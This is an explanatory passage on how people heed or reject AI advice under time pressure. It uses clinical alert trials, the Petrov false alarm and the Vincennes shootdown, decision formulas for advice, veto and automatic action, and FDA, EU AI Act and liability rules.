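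The calculation requires that advice be displayed at random. The display must change enough decisions, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a very uncertain answer. People must also respond in a consistent direction. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, distinguish people who ignore a recommendation, comply with it, defy it, or change their decision merely because some recommendation appeared. The usual calculation assumes that nobody defies the recommendation or changes their decision merely because one appeared.

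Finally, the advice must affect patients only by changing whether someone acts. This assumption is often unrealistic in an emergency, and McLaughlin and Spiess warn that it fails when a recommendation changes effort or timing. Suppose the alert also speeds up treatment for patients who would have been treated anyway, saving 3 more lives per 1,000 cases. The death rate with advice falls to 4.1%, and the formula gives 0.9 / 6, or 15 points. This result is wrong because it includes the lives saved by faster treatment in the effect of the 60 changed decisions.

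An instrument can also show what kinds of cases the advice affects. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 cases happen at night, and people act in 360 of these without advice and 390 with it. The advice then changes 30 decisions at night, which is half of the 60 it changes overall, although only 40% of cases happen at night. Researchers can learn this without knowing which 30 people the advice persuaded. It would not prove that tiredness or hurry made people more responsive, since night cases may also differ in other ways.

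McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole system that produces it, including how often it gives advice. They cite research by Noti and Chen in which people relied more on advice when the system sometimes withheld it. A trial that hides half of the alerts may therefore overstate how much people would follow a system that always shows them.

### Decisions, speed and outcomes

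Advice can change what people decide, how fast they decide or what happens afterwards. A trial large enough to measure one of these may be far too small to measure another. For an 80% chance of detecting the effects in the example, a trial would need about 560 cases for the 6-point effect on decisions but about 39,000 for the 0.6-point effect on deaths. The Kenyan trial had this problem, finding better treatment plans but no clear reduction in treatment failures.

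Speed is easy to mismeasure, because only people who act have a time to record. Suppose 900 people act without advice, after 60 seconds on average. With advice, the same 900 act after 55 seconds, and 60 others act after 120 seconds because their cases were harder to recognise. The average with advice is:

(900 × 55 + 60 × 120) / 960 ≈ 59 seconds

The advice made the original 900 people 5 seconds faster, but the average time fell by only 1 second. If the advice had persuaded more people in hard cases, the average could have risen. A better measure is the share of all cases in which someone has acted by a fixed time, such as 60 seconds, because it includes the people who never act.

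### Influence that logs miss

Some people use advice without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked them to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. For each physician, the researchers hid the AI's advice in one randomly chosen case.

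Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when the advice was hidden. A log would have recorded the other 73% as overrides. But when the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this increase was not statistically significant. These choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

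Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time with an AI recommendation and 47.1% of the time without one. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so it is uncertain whether the advice helped. The advice was poor, since always following it would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time, but Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that it prompted physicians to reconsider the case. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

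The effect of advice is even harder to detect when it confirms a decision. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may order antibiotics sooner after an alert, or cancel a test that would have revealed a different illness. The log records that she agreed with the alert, but she would order antibiotics even if the alert were hidden. To detect its influence, researchers would also need to record when she ordered the antibiotics, how confident she was and which other tests she ran.

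People can also learn to anticipate advice, as the Kenyan clinicians seem to have done, and hiding the advice on some cases does not undo what they have learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning whole clinics to work with or without the advice, but they then need more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to be alike.

When researchers can't randomise, they can compare changes over time as a system spreads. Suppose staff at each of two hospitals act in 88% of urgent cases. One hospital introduces alerts and its rate rises to 96%, while the other's rises to 90% without them. If both rates would otherwise have changed equally, the alerts raised the first hospital's rate by 6 points, from 90% to 96%. Jun and Lee's method would again put the forward persuasion rate at 6 / 10, or 60%. This estimate includes the effect of what staff learned from the alerts, but it is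 wrong if the first hospital also hired more nurses that year.

Advice can also change who gets blamed for a decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky, where judges could already see a defendant's predicted risk. From June 2011, they also got a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. Some judges had probably ignored the predictions before the change. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk threshold.

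The increase also appeared for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious. Albright argues that judges felt safer being lenient because they could share the blame if something went wrong. That is plausible, but judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

Public scrutiny can make people more likely to follow advice. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An experiment could separate fear of blame from persuasion by keeping the advice the same and randomly varying whether a supervisor will review each override.

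### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When people act on a correct warning, they can make it look false. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and medication, the patient's pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 50 of them would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. Staff treat 80% of the flagged patients, and treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases it could prevent. The number who still develop low blood pressure is:

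50 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 20

The alerts' positive predictive value appears to be 20%, but it would have been 50% if nobody had acted on them. The more often staff respond, the less accurate the alerts appear, because successful responses prevent the predicted events. Staff who judge the system by what happens to their patients could therefore lose trust in it.

Retraining the model can make this worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a model retrained on patients whom staff treated successfully may underestimate the risk to future patients who do not get the treatment.

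A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient's death makes the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while staying accurate after hospitals start using it, and that a drop in its ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

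Randomly hiding some alerts also shows how often the predicted event happens under ordinary care, when no one responds to the alert. That rate is the right comparison for deciding whether the alert adds anything. It is not the risk with no treatment at all, because some patients whose alerts are hidden will still get treatment when a nurse notices the problem.

### An experiment on urgency

To find out whether urgency makes people disregard advice, researchers need to randomise both the advice and the time available. Marcoccia and colleagues randomised advice and payments, and researchers could use the same design with a time limit in place of the payments.

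Suppose the correct decision is to act, the AI recommends it, and the experiment gives these results:

| Time available | Act without advice | Act with advice | Effect | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 80% | 92% | 12 points | 60% |
| Short | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 50% |

The interaction is the effect with little time minus the effect with ample time:

interaction = (80% − 60%) − (92% − 80%) = +8 points

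By this measure, hurry made the advice more influential. But hurried people also had more mistakes to correct, and the advice corrected a smaller share of them. If "disregard" means failing to take needed advice, hurry made people disregard it slightly more. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and report both measures.

The choice also affects how many decisions the experiment needs. Detecting the 8-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 3,100 decisions, while detecting the fall from 60% to 50% would take about 12,000. Both figures assume independent decisions, so the experiment would need more if each person made many of them.

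Swaroop and colleagues came close to this design with their alien puzzles, but they used online volunteers and imaginary patients. A better test would use dispatchers, nurses or pilots in a realistic simulator, with the same stakes in every condition. Each person should keep the same time limit throughout, because habits formed under pressure can persist after the pressure ends.

The experiment would also need to include some wrong advice, about as often as people get it at work. If hurry makes people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong, they are disregarding the AI, and if they accept more of both, they are deferring to it. Shortening the time before the advice and the time after it separately would show whether hurry weakens people's own judgment or keeps them from considering the AI's advice.

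It would be unethical to shorten the time available to treat real patients, but a hospital could add staff to randomly chosen shifts and randomly hide some alerts whose value is still uncertain. If the extra staff made people more responsive to the alerts, that would be good evidence that being busy had made them less so. Only the simulator could separate the effect of time per patient from the effect of competing tasks.

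## Designing oversight for urgent decisions

People can control an advisory system only if they are free to reject its advice. That freedom also lets them reject good advice or fail to act on it in time. Designers can avoid this problem by having the system act on its own, as automatic braking does, but then no one checks for mistakes before it acts. Which is better depends largely on how well hurried people can tell good advice from bad, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

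### A false alarm and a misreported airliner

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a base near Moscow, was supposed to report such launches to the country's leaders. A siren sounded, a red screen showed the word "launch", and the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles.

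Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that his instructions were to go by the computer. But radar operators told him they had seen no missiles, and he doubted that a real alert could have passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. He phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

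Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Dismissing the alert was reasonable even at those odds, because reporting a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Reporting a real attack would have helped the Soviet Union retaliate but would probably have saved few of the people in the missiles' path.

Five years later, on 3 July 1988, the hurried crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing. The crew told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

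The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how this happened. One operator picked up a military signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Another crew member repeatedly reported that the airliner was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the possible threat, during which the gunboats took up most of his attention.

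The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's Aegis computers. But Aegis made no recommendation and could not identify types of aircraft, so he had no machine advice to reject. Its correct data reached him through several people under great stress. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe doubted that it had settled the decision.

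In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, Cox (2018) partly blames the computer. By this account, the system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a Navy jet that was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 investigation found no mix-up involving the airliner's final number and attributed the false reports to stress or a misread display. If Cox is right, a calm crew could have made the same mistake.

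### When acting automatically beats advising

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected value of their decisions. Designers can use the same method to compare a machine that advises with one that acts.

Let p be the probability that an alert is true, B the benefit of acting on a true alert and C the cost of acting on a false one. People heed a share h₁ of true alerts and h₀ of false ones. The average value per alert is:

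automatic action = pB − (1 − p)C

advice = p × h₁ × B − (1 − p) × h₀ × C

Subtracting the second from the first shows that automatic action is better when:

p(1 − h₁)B > (1 − p)(1 − h₀)C

The left side is the benefit people lose by ignoring true alerts, and the right side is the harm they prevent by rejecting false ones.

Suppose people heed 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. Automatic action adds a benefit, B, for each true alert people would have ignored and a harm, C, for each false alert they would have ignored. If only 20% of alerts are true, automatic action is better when 0.02B > 0.64C, or B > 32C. If 80% are true, it is better when 0.08B > 0.16C, or B > 2C. When more of the alerts are true, a much smaller benefit relative to the harm is enough to justify letting the machine act alone.

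Rearranging the formula shows where hurry matters:

B / C > [(1 − p) / p] × [(1 − h₀) / (1 − h₁)]

The last fraction shows how many times more often people reject a false alert than a true one. In the example it is 80% / 10%, or 8. Hurry could lower it by making people reject more true alerts or accept more false ones. The table uses invented rates and assumes that 20% of alerts are true.

| How people respond | True alerts heeded | False alerts heeded | Automatic action is better if |
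|---|---|---|---|
| With enough time | 90% | 20% | B > 32C |
| Hurried, and missing more alerts | 60% | 10% | B > 9C |
| Hurried, and accepting more alerts | 95% | 80% | B > 16C |

Whether hurry makes people follow a machine more or less, it strengthens the case for automatic action, because in both cases people have become worse at telling true alerts from false ones. That matters more for this choice than how often they follow the machine.

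In the Copenhagen trial, obeying every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. Automatic dispatch would therefore have been better if recognising one more arrest was worth sending those responses. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the software hid about half of the alerts from the dispatchers.

Designers can also have the machine act automatically on only the alerts most likely to be true. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are true, and the machine is especially confident about 10 alerts, 8 of which are true. If B is 20 times C and people heed alerts at the same rates as before, advising on all 100 would be better than acting automatically on all 100, but acting automatically on those 10 and advising on the other 90 would be better still.

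### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats C as fixed, but the harm from a false alarm depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. A dispatcher can call back an ambulance that nobody needs, but a ship's crew that shoots down an airliner cannot undo it. Automatic action is easier to justify when people can reverse it before it does much harm.

The case for automating urgent decisions also assumes that automation leaves people's abilities unchanged. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses how automating industrial processes can add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them. If a machine handles all the ordinary cases, its operator gets less practice for the difficult ones. After a few years of automating its response to alerts, a hospital may have staff who are worse at judging them. Automation would then look better than it did at first,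 partly because it had weakened the staff's judgment.

An attacker can make a system's past accuracy a poor guide to how it will perform. If a weapon fires automatically at anything that looks like an attack, an enemy could provoke it with a fake one. Safeguards against false alarms can create the opposite weakness, because a machine programmed to spare every aircraft that looks civilian would be easy to fool. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was in a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian signal, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use a corridor as a disguise.

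For very rare events, p may be unknown. No one could estimate from experience what share of Soviet missile alerts were true, because there had never been an American attack.

Finally, the formula leaves out responsibility. People may reasonably want a human to answer for a decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. But leaving the decision to a person does not guarantee that anyone will answer for it. US Department of Defense investigators recommended no disciplinary action over the airliner. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

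### A default action with a veto

A machine can also announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless someone objects. Airbus's autopilot function for collision avoidance does roughly this, flying the manoeuvre unless the pilot takes over.

This differs from advice only when nobody responds in time. An unanswered recommendation leads to no action, while an unanswered countdown leads to action. Suppose people manage to judge a share t of the alerts before time runs out, and that true and false alerts are equally likely to go unjudged. Then:

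value of veto − value of advice = (1 − t) × [pB − (1 − p)C]

The veto is therefore better whenever acting on an unchecked alert is worthwhile on average, which requires B > 4C if 20% of alerts are true. Fully automatic action is better than the veto only when people's judgment does more harm than good. With the original heeding rates of 90% and 20%, that requires B > 32C.

| Share of alerts that are true | Advice is best | Veto is best | Fully automatic action is best |
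|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | B below 4C | B from 4C to 32C | B above 32C |
| 80% | B below 0.25C | B from 0.25C to 2C | B above 2C |

The share of alerts that people can judge in time, t, does not affect these boundaries, but it does affect how much the choice between advice and a veto matters. If people can judge 95% of alerts in time, the two give nearly the same results. If they can judge only 10%, almost every outcome depends on the default, so people have little real control whichever default the designers choose.

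Acting on Petrov's missile alert could have started an accidental nuclear war, so doing nothing was clearly the safer default. When a car is about to hit a stationary truck, braking is usually safer than doing nothing.

People may also check less carefully when they hold a veto than when they must approve each action, because they can let the countdown run out without looking. They also need information from a source other than whoever proposed the action. The captain of the Vincennes practised "command by negation", in which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects. Crist concluded that this had made him even more dependent on his adviser's reports, although he still gave the order to fire himself.

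### Helping people judge in time

Designers who want people to keep making the decision can try to help them decide better. The evidence for the options below comes from accident investigations and separate studies, so it cannot show which works best.

Designers can show fewer alerts, but this usually means losing some true ones. Suppose a system gives 100 alerts, 20 of them true, and a stricter threshold leaves 50, 18 of them true. Staff who heeded 90% of the true alerts before caught 18 cases, so they would now have to heed every true alert to catch as many. Staff who heeded 60% caught 12, so they would now need to heed only 67%. Cutting alerts therefore helps most where people are already missing many true ones. It also saves time and reduces needless actions, which may justify it even where people miss few.

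Earlier advice gives people more time to check, but more of it will be wrong, as with the warnings about low blood pressure and car collisions. A better display can save time without making the advice less accurate. The large screens that the captain of the Vincennes relied on could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on what people told him. Crowe recommended putting vital data on those screens, and examining whether they could show if an aircraft was climbing or descending.

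A second person can catch mistakes, but only if they judge independently. If two people each miss 10% of false alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%, but if the second trusts the first, they will still miss 10%. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. Changes to the crew's organisation had also put an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a double check.

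People can also keep a correct judgment to themselves because they assume someone else knows better. Cox writes that the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, concluded that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture. Petrov's radar operators were more useful because they reported what their own equipment showed, even though it conflicted with the main system. In hospitals, remote nurses who screen alerts can provide a similar check when there is time.

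Rehearsal can make checking faster and show designers how people behave under pressure. After the shootdown, Crist suggested that the Navy use battle simulations to measure how crews perform when overloaded. Such exercises should include both correct and incorrect alerts, since a crew that practises only real attacks may learn to treat every alert as one. Petrov thought his civilian education had helped him, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who "were taught to give and obey orders". He believed any of them would have reported the attack, and their training would have served them well only if the missiles had been real.

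### American rules for time-critical medical software

In the United States, urgency can determine whether medical software counts as a regulated device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

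In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for such a review. Software that raises an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, therefore remains a device. This does not ban the software, but makes it a focus of the FDA's oversight.

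The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that the 2022 version had excluded urgent software under the third criterion, which covers the kind of recommendation the software gives. Urgency now counts only under the fourth. The FDA also said it would not enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But the software must meet all the other criteria, so urgent software still doesn't qualify. For example, the exemption can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

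The FDA's category of urgent decisions seems broad. A doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack within 24 hours could well have ten minutes to read an explanation, while a doctor treating a cardiac arrest does not. The guidance treats both decisions as too urgent for independent review.

In FDA's March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information. The evidence does not establish this as a general rule. Time pressure made people copy more of an AI's mistakes in the alien puzzles when the advice came first, but the experiment with pathologists found no clear increase in automation bias.

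The FDA's conclusion does not really depend on this rule, though. A clinician who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation cannot check it properly, whether she then follows it or dismisses it.

The guidance contains much less about good advice that nobody uses. Its definition of automation bias includes failing to act, but only when the software gave no prompt. It recommends avoiding information overload and putting the most important information first, which should help people use good advice as well as reject bad advice. However, it doesn't recommend that developers show that clinicians heed true alerts.

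The FDA lists drug-interaction and allergy alerts among its examples of software that can be exempt from device rules if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Hospital staff override most of these alerts, often appropriately, and regulating them as devices might not reduce inappropriate overrides. But under this exemption, a system can satisfy the FDA's concern about over-reliance even if clinicians hardly use it.

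### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

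These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of a product or serve as its safety component. The stand-alone group includes systems that prioritise emergency calls. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a modern version of Petrov's computer.

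Article 14 explicitly protects the freedom to reject advice and mentions over-reliance, but it has no provision about people who reject correct advice or never notice it. A developer could give users a clear explanation, an override button and a warning about automation bias, and users could still miss or ignore every correct alert. A regulator might object that such oversight is not "effective", since Article 14 says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. But the article refers to risks that arise from using the system, and it is unclear whether these include the harm from not using its advice.

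When an AI identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate. Separate checks matter because several people can confirm the same false report, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

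To address both kinds of mistake, regulators could ask developers to measure how often people heed true alerts and how often they heed false ones under realistic time limits. If people heeded many false alerts, that would suggest over-reliance. If they heeded few true alerts, that would suggest that people were not using good advice. The rule should not set a target for overall compliance, because developers could meet it by persuading people to accept every alert.

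### The legal risk of disagreeing with an AI

Doctors who reject an AI's advice also have to consider what a jury might think later. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which mock jurors considered malpractice claims against radiologists. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused permanent damage, and 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that killed the patient, and 78.7% took the patient's side when the AI had flagged the cancer. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

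Many jurors would probably have blamed a radiologist for a missed bleed or cancer even without the AI, so these percentages don't measure the AI's influence. The cases also include only situations in which the AI turned out to be right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alerts will not be sued over them, so jurors see only the decision that went wrong, and they know how it ended. Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, which suggests that some had assumed it was nearly always right.

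If doctors expect juries to react this way, they have a reason to follow alerts they think are false. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warned that doctors might order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. In the formula, fear of a lawsuit could raise h₁ a little and h₀ a lot. Doctors would miss fewer true alerts, but their judgment would add less to the machine's.

Petrov faced a similar imbalance. He told the BBC that if he had passed the false alarm on, "nobody would have said a word against it". Dismissing it breached his instructions, and he could have been blamed for a catastrophe if he had been wrong.

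Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. This is useful for a radiologist who can re-examine a scan, but less so for a doctor who has to act within seconds. If a court judged an urgent decision by whether the doctor double-checked, it would be expecting a review that the FDA thinks the doctor is unlikely to have time for.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would help a doctor who followed wrong advice without time to check it, but depending on its wording, it might not help a doctor who rejected correct advice without time to check it. Following the AI would then be even safer legally than disagreeing with it, giving hurried doctors one more reason to follow it.
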